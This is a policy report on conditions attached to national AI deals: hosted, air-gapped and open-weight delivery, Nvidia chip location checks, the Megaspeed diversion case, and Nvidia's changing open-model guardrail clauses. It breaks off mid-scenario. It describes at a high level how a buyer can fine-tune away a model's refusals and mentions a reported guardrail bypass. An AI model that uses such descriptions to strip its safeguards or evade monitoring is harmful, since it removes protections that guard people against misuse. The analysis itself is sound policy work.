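# Safety Conditions in National AI Deals, from Nvidia to OpenAI for Countries

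## What suppliers sell to governments and where conditions can be attached

A national AI stack is the set of chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications that a government treats as its own AI capacity, whoever supplies them. Politicians and vendors often call it "sovereign AI", although few countries make much of it themselves. Most buy the important parts from a handful of companies, the largest of them American: chips from Nvidia, cloud software from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, and models from OpenAI and its competitors. Each sale is a chance to attach conditions, such as a ban on using a model for mass surveillance or on passing chips to another country. How effective a condition is depends a good deal on what the supplier hands over.

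### The layers, and why governments want them

The bottom layer of the stack is electricity and chips, mainly the graphics processors that Nvidia designs. Data centres house the chips, and cloud software divides their computing power among users. The next layer is models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The top layer is applications, such as an assistant for tax inspectors.

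CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often describe these layers as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce used a different list when it invited American companies to assemble packages for export. Its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) leaves out energy and makes security measures for AI models a separate layer.

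CSET sorts governments' motives for wanting a stack into national interest (defence and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over sensitive data and less reliance on foreigners) and soft power. Singapore, for instance, has paid for models that handle South-East Asian languages better than American ones do. Governments also fear being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare AI with satellite navigation in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

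Most states cannot build an AI equivalent of Galileo. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and count only 32 countries with AI-specific data centres. Governments therefore buy from suppliers, who sell them "sovereignty as a service", local clouds and hardware bundles that, according to the paper, "simulate autonomy while deepening dependency".

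*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe, decide and act). A ministry may own the building that houses an AI system and still need a foreign engineer to keep the system running. Similarly, a supplier can keep the legal right to forbid a use without being able to detect it.

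### Three ways of delivering a model

A health ministry might want a model to help its epidemiologists read laboratory reports. An analyst there might then ask it which mutations would let a certain animal virus spread between people. Both an outbreak team and someone planning a biological attack would have good reason to ask this. How the request is handled depends on where the model runs.

**Access over the supplier's cloud.** The model stays on the supplier's computers, and the ministry sends its question and receives the answer over a network. The supplier can inspect both because its machines process them. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, states that its systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and for signs that a customer is breaking its code of conduct. A filter might therefore flag the analyst's question, and a Microsoft employee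 might read it. The ministry would normally get a chance to explain itself, but Microsoft can suspend or end access after severe or repeated abuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further by requiring 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

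Even on this route, customers can negotiate what the supplier sees. Microsoft lets eligible customers with highly sensitive data apply for modified monitoring if they do not want it to store their prompts or have staff review them. A health ministry is the sort of customer that would apply. If Microsoft agreed, it could still switch the service off, but it would be less likely to find out that it had reason to.

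**Installation in the buyer's data centre.** The supplier's model and software run on machines on the buyer's premises. Some installations keep a link to the supplier, while air-gapped ones have no connection to the supplier or the internet. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* documentation describes such an air-gapped product as "operated entirely within your sovereign perimeter". Google offers its Gemini models in air-gapped installations. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), customers get the audit logs and access controls, and early users include a technology agency that serves Singapore's police and other home-affairs services.

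When a ministry runs Gemini in an air-gapped room, an analyst's question never reaches Google. The model may still refuse to answer, because refusals learned in training are part of the weights, and a filter installed alongside it may block the question. But the record of the question goes to the ministry's own administrators. Google also cannot cut off the ministry's access immediately. It has to rely on slower forms of pressure, such as the contract and the ministry's wish for repairs and newer versions. Google may also retain some technical control over the weights. SC Media reported that the Gemini package includes confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a processor works on it. In principle, the same technique can stop the people who run the machines from copying the weights.

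**Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights, and the ministry downloads them under a licence and runs them wherever it likes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. After a download, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. Only the refusals trained into the model can then block the analyst's question, and the ministry's engineers can weaken those with some further training, known as fine-tuning. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that once its own open models were released, it could neither add protections nor revoke an attacker's access. It added that some organisations would need extra safeguards to match those on its hosted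 products.

A host can also fix a fault for all its users at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer of an open model cannot guarantee that anyone installs an update. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that customer checks and usage monitoring pass to the platforms that distribute a model and to those who deploy it. When a government ministry deploys the model, it therefore supervises itself unless another domestic body has the power and the will to supervise it.

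Real deals mix these routes. A government may rent a closed model for office work, install another for its police, and fine-tune an open one for its national language. To interpret a promise about "the AI" in such a deal, one needs to know which model it covers and how that model is delivered.

### Where a condition comes from

The most familiar source of conditions is the supplier's contract, which usually incorporates a usage policy listing permitted and forbidden uses. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, for example, become part of the customer's agreement. Where a local partner resells the product, however, "Customer" in those terms means the partner. A ministry that buys from the partner is then bound by Google's rules only to the extent that its contract with the partner includes them. Enforcing contract terms also requires someone to notice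 a breach and be willing to act against a government, perhaps in that government's own courts.

A condition can instead be built into the technology. A guardrail, for example, is a trained behaviour, filter or setting that makes a model refuse or block certain requests. It works even if the people using the model have never read the contract, and it lasts unless the buyer is able to remove it and does so.

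The exporting state is a third source of conditions. An export licence, which is a government's permission to ship controlled goods, may impose them on the buyer. The United States has used such licences mainly for chips, but in June 2026 it extended them to a model that customers reached over the internet. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a more specialised model. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski stress that they had no contractual remedy. Axios reported that Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

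The order's legal basis is contested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and mentions a customer's lawsuit against the order. However the courts rule, the practical lesson for a foreign ministry is that the supplier's government, as well as the supplier, may be able to stop access to a hosted model.

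Lastly, conditions can come from the law of the host country. Song and colleagues describe "compliance wrappers", safeguards that adapt a global system to local rules. In national AI deals, however, the customer writes the law. A state can forbid its police to use a model in a certain way, but it can also exempt them, or order the supplier to change what the model will talk about.

Conditions differ in purpose as well as origin. A safety condition is meant to prevent harm from the AI system or its use, such as a rule that the model must refuse to help design a pathogen. A security condition is meant to prevent theft, diversion or unauthorised access to chips or weights, such as a rule that the chips stay in a named building. The two overlap, because a thief who takes the weights can remove the model's safeguards. But good security does not make a deal safe, because a ministry could guard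 its data centre perfectly and still use the model to track dissidents.

Press releases about "secure and trusted" AI tend to blur this difference. The Fable episode shows how export controls, which exist mostly to keep technology out of the wrong hands, can also serve the other purpose. The controls were reportedly triggered in June by a guardrail bypass that Anthropic called narrow and minor. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) links their lifting to a promise of stronger cybersecurity safeguards, though Axios found it unclear at the time what Anthropic had changed.

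### Dangerous-capability testing and the Seoul commitments

The most demanding safety practice at the leading AI developers is dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could give serious help with severe harms such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Testers first try to bring out everything the model can do, since a refusal reveals little about its capabilities. They may give it expert questions or hacking tasks, or run an "uplift" trial, which compares what novices achieve with and without the model's help. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. It found that at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version on most of the biological tests, and concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

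A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links such results to required safeguards. It typically names a capability threshold, such as giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and commits the company to protect a model's weights better and restrict its use once the model reaches that threshold. If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these policies to September 2023.

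Frameworks are thus slightly older than the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which people usually treat as their origin. A few laboratories already had them when sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment at Seoul to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

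Several signatories appear repeatedly in national AI deals, as suppliers, buyers or both. The UK government published the original list of signatories, MLex (2025) reported the later additions, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which companies have published a safety framework.

| Company | Part in national AI | Signed | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, open-weight models | February 2025 | Yes |
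| Microsoft | Cloud, hosted models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud, hosted models | May 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Models | May 2024 | Yes |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Buyer of chips, developer of models | May 2024 | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute, TII (Abu Dhabi) | State-backed developer of open-weight models | May 2024 | No |
| Naver (South Korea) | Developer of models, cloud | May 2024 | Yes |

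Google and Anthropic also signed in May 2024 and have frameworks. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that markets "sovereign" model infrastructure to foreign governments, signed too, but METR listed no framework from it. A "yes" in the table does not mean that a company has done all it promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, and the three that lacked them included Nvidia's and Naver's.

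The commitments fit exports poorly. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a national model built on last year's open weights may fall outside them. They call for companies to share sensitive details with trusted actors such as their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company is headquartered. A ministry in Abu Dhabi or Nairobi that buys from OpenAI has no such claim to those details. The commitments also call for developers to consider the context in which they deploy a model, which surely includes a foreign ministry's air-gapped data centre. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 rested partly on monitoring that would catch and shut down successful attacks. If a model like that ran in a disconnected data centre, its test results would still hold, but part of the protection that justified its release would be gone.

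### Five questions and the evidence for answering them

Whether any of this follows the technology abroad is something to check deal by deal, with the same questions each time:

1. Whom does the supplier accept as a customer?
2. Which uses are barred?
3. What does anyone test before delivery?
4. What can the supplier still see afterwards?
5. What can it still stop?

Public documents rarely answer all five questions. Suppliers and governments keep most contracts secret, citing commercial reasons or national security. Many of the agreements that ministers sign publicly are memoranda of understanding, which record intentions and usually create no legally enforceable duty. Often the only evidence is a press statement. When OpenAI (2025) announced its programme for national partnerships, it promised to "continue evolving security and safety controls" but named no test that a model must pass before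 a country receives it. Official acts can be just as obscure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observed that the US government had not disclosed its June order, so early accounts relied on Anthropic's description. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would harm them out of proportion to the public benefit.

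The different kinds of evidence therefore need to be kept separate. A published contract or licence shows what the parties owe each other. Terms reported by journalists are only as reliable as their sources. A company's statement about its own safeguards may well be accurate, but it binds the company far less than a contract clause would. An unpublished contract may contain strict safety terms or none, so where no available document shows which, the answer has to be "not public".

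## Nvidia's chips: customer checks, location software and the Megaspeed case

For most governments outside China, the first large purchase in a national AI project is hardware from Nvidia. It is hard to attach conditions on use to chips, because the calculations that train an AI tutor for schoolchildren look much like those that train a system to pick faces out of a crowd. Buyers can also run chips they own without anyone's permission. Most controls on chips therefore concern who receives them and where they stay.

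### What a country buys and what it signs

A typical order includes racks of processors, the networking equipment that lets thousands of them work as one machine, software for running AI on them, and a support contract. Nvidia's engineers often help with the design. But the government may not place the order itself. In many countries, a telecoms operator or local cloud company builds the data centre and rents computing time to ministries. That company may buy servers containing Nvidia's processors from another manufacturer, which leaves the ministry two or three contracts away from Nvidia.

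Nvidia's chips and software come under separate terms. Nvidia (2025) publishes a standard licence agreement for software such as AI Enterprise, its package for building and running AI applications. The agreement requires customers to comply with all applicable laws and to use the software consistently with Nvidia's "Trustworthy AI" terms and human-rights policy, which are separate documents.

The export clause is more specific. It bars the customer from passing Nvidia's products or technology, without any legally required licence, to embargoed countries, to anyone it knows will use them to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to known military and military-intelligence users covered by US trade law. "Products or technology" seems broad enough to include chips. But the list covers only transfers, so if a ministry keeps the software and its own scientists start designing missiles,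 the relevant limit is the customer's general promise to obey US export law.

The agreement itself does not cap the size or capability of a model that the customer trains, or require anyone to test it. The clearest limit on what a customer may build is a ban on using the software to develop products that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia also disclaims responsibility for dangerous uses. It has not tested or certified the software for "Critical Applications", which include medical and military systems, and it makes the customer solely responsible for building in enough safety features.

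Nvidia has some ways to enforce these terms. It can audit a customer, normally no more than once a year, and the software may collect data on settings, performance and usage, partly to detect licence breaches and malicious activity. Nvidia can end the licence after a material breach, but the customer gets 30 days to fix the breach if it can be fixed. If the licence ends, the customer must stop using the software and destroy its copies. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, so Nvidia doesn't have to sue a foreign government in that government's own courts.

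These powers look better suited to detecting unpaid fees than abuse. The audit clause focuses on underpayment and interest, and performance data would show that the processors were in use, but not what for. A ministry that lost its licence would still own working chips and could try to run them with other software.

### How to find out where a chip is

Nvidia's recent data-centre processors can prove their identity through a procedure called attestation. Each chip holds its own secret key. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report on its firmware and settings, signed with that key. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it isn't a replay of an old one.

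Attestation is mostly used for confidential computing, which encrypts data while it is being processed and which Google includes in its air-gapped Gemini package. A model developer can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only after attestation confirms that the chip is running in confidential mode. This is a useful security condition, but it can make a safety condition harder to check because the encryption also hides the customer's data. It protects a police force's queries about dissidents as well as it protects a hospital's records.

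Neither technique reveals where a chip is, but a verifier can work out its maximum distance by timing the reply. If a signal travels at speed *v* and the answer arrives after time *t*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within about 1,000 kilometres. It could be in a data centre around Kuala Lumpur but not in Hong Kong, which is some 2,600 kilometres away and would need 26 milliseconds even over a direct fibre line.

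Someone faking a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply is ambiguous because network congestion can also cause one.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Because such a tool is optional, a smuggler would leave it off, though an honest owner could use it to show an inspector that its chips were in the right country.

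### Kill switches and the Chip Security Act

Tracking became a public dispute in the summer of 2025. American politicians were proposing to put tracking or shut-off features into exported chips, while Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia because they suspected that such features already existed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the Chinese worry concerned "tracking and positioning" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia replied in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, whom MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies as a former US government cybersecurity official.

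Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so an attacker who found the switch could do great damage. Reber cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and the chip made users trust the technology less. Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He does not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

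This is a strong argument against remote disabling, especially for governments that already fear a foreign cut-off. It is much weaker against a location check, because a chip can sign a message about its whereabouts without letting anyone turn it off, and the feature need not be secret. The main drawback of a location check is the loss of confidentiality, since a defence ministry may not want the US government to know where its computers are.

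Supporters of mandatory checks can point to how much smuggling the existing rules have failed to prevent. On 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) jointly reported that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants, in six investigations under the current administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Blacklists alone do not solve the problem either. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that institutions already on a blacklist bought the chips.

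The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. When members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

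The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a signal the chip sends when it comes online, an attestation by the company, or a periodic on-site audit.

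That choice makes the bill much looser than its reputation as a tracking law suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could settle for audits, and that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this point requires little. Unannounced visits would address the problem, but the bill does not require them.

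However, signals alone would not work for every government customer. A chip in an air-gapped data centre cannot answer a server on the internet, so the verifier could not tell it apart from a chip being shipped to Shenzhen. Somebody would still have to count the chips in person at the most "sovereign" installations.

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still a bill. Its supporters want to attach it, with two other chip measures, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for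 the chip measures for the first time.

Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. This would come much closer to remote control of the chips, because whoever issued the licences could in effect disable a foreign government's chips by declining to renew one.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed International, a private cloud company in Singapore, is the best public evidence of how Nvidia's customer checks work in practice. Megaspeed is the type of intermediary through which governments obtain computing power. It was one of Nvidia's bigger customers for years, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped broker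 $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies.

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed advanced Nvidia chips to China, where US rules bar their sale. Megaspeed denies it. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no violations. Nvidia has said that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, but the Justice Department's criminal inquiry continues. Singapore is separately investigating suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

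According to the joint statement of the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, agents from BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. On this account, the government noticed the problem first, and Nvidia acted after the request for its records.

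What happened after the ban is harder to establish. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg's finding from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, for $787m, or about $45,000 a chip. Nvidia says it had stopped all sales and shipments five months earlier. It says the ban has stayed in place and that it has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission.

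An import after the cut-off does not necessarily mean that Nvidia broke its own ban. The chips could have come from a server manufacturer's stock, for example, or from an earlier order. But if a customer on the "no sell" list can still receive $787 million worth of new processors through other companies, the list prevents little more than direct purchases.

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. This may matter more than the late imports, because an inspector using a list that omits 50,000 chips could find every listed chip in the right rack and learn nothing about the rest.

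Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its own inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had told Washington it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

Location signals tied to each chip's key would have helped here by giving investigators a count that did not depend on anyone's sales records. But the signals would have had to cover every chip from the factory onwards, including those that reached Megaspeed through other manufacturers.

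The US government was slow to bar sales to Megaspeed. By Nvidia's account, it asked US officials in November 2025 whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and they said no. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, four departments had wanted the company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, for months. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after its agents had visited the company's premises. Until then, the main barrier to new sales was Nvidia's voluntary ban. Only four days before the listing, BIS had begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and Malaysia, under a rule that also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU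 Remote Access*, 2026).

The Entity List entry covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives the grounds as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not state that diversion had occurred. US companies now need a licence to sell the seven companies anything covered by export controls, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. The listing also makes it harder for the seven to get spare parts and updates, which is the closest thing to control over chips that a customer already has.

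The case also exposed a conflict of interest at the top of Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging a personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over for eleven days, until the board reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the Megaspeed listing. By 1 December he was facing questions from Congress, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

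Whatever those inquiries find, Nvidia decides internally which customers go on a "no sell" list, and it has a large financial interest in those decisions. In this case its chief executive also had a personal interest. Neither a buyer's government nor a rival customer can see how Nvidia makes such decisions. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner as of 10 November 2026, seventeen months after the ban.

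### When the approved buyer is the problem

Even if Nvidia knew every reseller's stock and every chip reported its location, an interior ministry could buy ten thousand processors with a valid order and use them to train a model that picks out likely protest organisers from phone records. If it kept the processors in the declared building and let inspectors in whenever they asked, it would pass every check that investigators applied to Megaspeed and every check that the Chip Security Act would add, because all of them are about diversion.

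US export law covers some misuse by the owner of the chips, chiefly work on weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The ministry's project involves neither. The remaining restrictions are the ethical and human-rights conditions in the software licence, which might well forbid the project. Nvidia could rely on them only if it learned what the ministry was doing. An air-gapped data centre would send Nvidia no usage data, and auditors would have to check much more than licence counts.

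Testing for dangerous capabilities is even further removed from supplying chips. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) applies Nvidia's safety framework to the company's own models. It is up to customers to test the models they train on Nvidia's chips. If the ministry trained a model on virology data without building in refusals, the chip supplier would have no occasion to find out how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

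If a journalist or a defector told Nvidia about such a project, Nvidia could end the software licence and refuse the next order. The refusal could hurt the government, which would need new chips every few years to keep up. But Nvidia would be turning away a large and otherwise lawful customer on its own initiative. In the Megaspeed case, a federal investigation prompted Nvidia's ban, and it is still unclear how $787 million worth of Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed five months later.

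## Nvidia's open model licences: the guardrail clause and its removal

Nvidia also gives away open-weight models. Its Nemotron family handles language, and other families cover robotics, biology and weather forecasting. A ministry that downloads one will need processors to run it, which is one good reason for Nvidia not to charge for the weights.

Nvidia's intended market for its open models includes governments. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, describes them as models that organisations can "customize with local data and deploy on infrastructure they control". According to Nvidia's *Open Source at NVIDIA* page, the companies helping to develop Nemotron include Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, and the cloud arm of South Korea's Naver.

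Once a ministry has the weights, the licence is almost the only way Nvidia can impose conditions. Under Nvidia's main open licence during 2025, users who weakened a model's guardrails lost the right to use it. Nvidia has since dropped this safety condition from the licences for its current language models.

### How the terms changed

The NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement of 14 June 2024 has no guardrail clause. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models for free. It encourages users to reduce bias and harm, but forbids only uses that break the law, such as "illegal surveillance". Later versions replace this passage with a link to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) web page, which has almost the same wording.

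These ethics terms are weaker than their name suggests. A ban on illegal surveillance does little to restrain a government that can make its surveillance legal. An interior ministry that used a model to identify likely protest organisers would probably comply with the terms if its parliament had authorised the project.

The guardrail clause dates from 6 January 2025 at the latest, when Nvidia published it with Cosmos 1.0, a family of video-generating models for developers of robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia warned that the models could produce toxic or indecent footage and supplied a separate package, Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail, to screen for it. Under the clause, users who "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail contained in the model would automatically lose all their rights under the licence. Nvidia kept this wording in its version of 28 April 2025.

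By September 2025 Nvidia had softened the clause. The version on the download page for *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*, a model that interprets video, lets users remove a guardrail if they replace it with a "substantially similar" one. The full text that Nvidia issued on 24 October 2025 adds that the replacement must be "appropriate for your use case". The text does not define "substantially similar" or name anyone to judge the replacement.

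Nvidia then wrote a new licence, the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License of 15 December 2025, which has no guardrail clause or ethics terms and grants irrevocable rights. Users lose those rights only if they sue someone for copyright or patent infringement over the model or its output. On 2 April 2026 Nvidia released an almost identical text for wider use, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. Its name differs by one word from that of the 2024 and 2025 licence, so the two are easy to confuse on a model's download page.

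Nvidia soon moved its main model families to OpenMDW-1.1, a licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reproduces the full text, which is less than a page long. The licence allows people to deal in the model "without restriction".

| Terms | Guardrail duty | Use restrictions | What ends the user's rights | Export compliance | Nvidia's power to change the terms |
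|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, June 2024 | None | No illegal uses | An infringement suit over the model; rights also depend on "full compliance" | Required | Yes, to meet legal and regulatory requirements |
| Open Model License, January and April 2025 | Leave guardrails intact | No illegal uses | Weakening a guardrail; an infringement suit; rights also depend on "full compliance" | Required | Yes, to meet legal and regulatory requirements |
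| Open Model License, September and October 2025 | Leave guardrails intact or substitute similar ones | No illegal uses; narrow models not for general purposes | Weakening a guardrail without a substitute; an infringement suit; rights also depend on "full compliance" | Required | Yes, to meet legal and regulatory requirements |
| Nemotron Open Model License, December 2025 | None | None beyond export law | An infringement suit over the model or its output | Required | None |
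| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | None | None beyond export law | An infringement suit over the model or its output | Required | None |
| OpenMDW-1.1, May 2026 | None | None | An infringement suit over the model, unless the user was sued first | Not mentioned | None |

Nvidia's power to change the terms, shown in the last column, may matter more to a foreign government than the guardrail clause. Under the 2024 and 2025 licences, Nvidia could rewrite the terms to comply with new legal requirements, and existing users had to accept the new version or stop using the model. If the US government had imposed conditions on open models, as it did on Anthropic's hosted ones in June 2026, Nvidia could have passed them on to every ministry that already had a copy. Nvidia cannot do this under the irrevocable licences.

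Nvidia's own licences all require users to obey US export and sanctions rules, including limits on who may receive a product and what they may do with it. OpenMDW-1.1 has no such requirement. Any export law that covers the model still applies, but Nvidia cannot treat a violation as a breach of contract.

### Which models still carry the clause

Nvidia releases its current Nemotron models under OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 28 May that Nvidia would use the licence for future releases of Nemotron, Cosmos and two other model families. By mid-August, Dolan counted 19 Nvidia models under it, including the largest Nemotron 3 model. Nvidia lists the whole Nemotron 3 family under OpenMDW-1.1 and gives the same licence on the download page for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. It plans to release the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027.

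Nemotron 3 moved to the new Nemotron licence in stages. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that Nvidia released the first model in the family under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which then contained the softened guardrail clause. Nvidia also released a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, under that licence, but later switched it to the new one. A ministry that had downloaded Super under the old terms could download it again and accept the new terms.

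The clause still applies to some older and more specialised models. For Isaac GR00T (robotics), Earth-2 (weather) and BioNeMo (biology), Nvidia lists both the NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no guardrail duty, so the terms depend on the individual model. BioNeMo is the family whose misuse would worry biosecurity experts most, and some of its models keep the clause. However, the clause protects only guardrails that a model has, and a program that predicts protein shapes may have none.

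Some models also come with more than one version of the clause. The download page for Nvidia's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* shows the strict early 2025 wording, which makes no allowance for substitutes. The pages for the Cosmos 1.0 video models show the same wording but also link to the address where Nvidia later posted the October 2025 text, so a careful user would have to ask Nvidia which version applies.

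### A ministry removes a refusal

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example downloads an Nvidia language model that refuses to answer its epidemiologists' question about mutations in an animal virus. The ministry's engineers write several hundred similar questions with full answers and train the model on them until it stops refusing. They add no new filter because they trust their colleagues.

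Under the June 2024 licence, Nvidia could object only if the ministry used the model illegally after this change.

Under the licences of January and April 2025, the ministry's rights would end as soon as the engineers weakened the refusal, and Nvidia would not have to give notice. Nvidia could sue in California, or ask a court in the ministry's own country for an urgent order to stop using the model. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, so Nvidia might have to sue for breach of contract instead.

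The ministry could argue in its defence that "guardrail" means a separate filter, like the one Nvidia supplied with Cosmos, and not refusal behaviour learned in training. But the licence's definition of "Model" includes the learned weights, where that behaviour is stored. Nvidia probably has the stronger argument, though the wording leaves some doubt.

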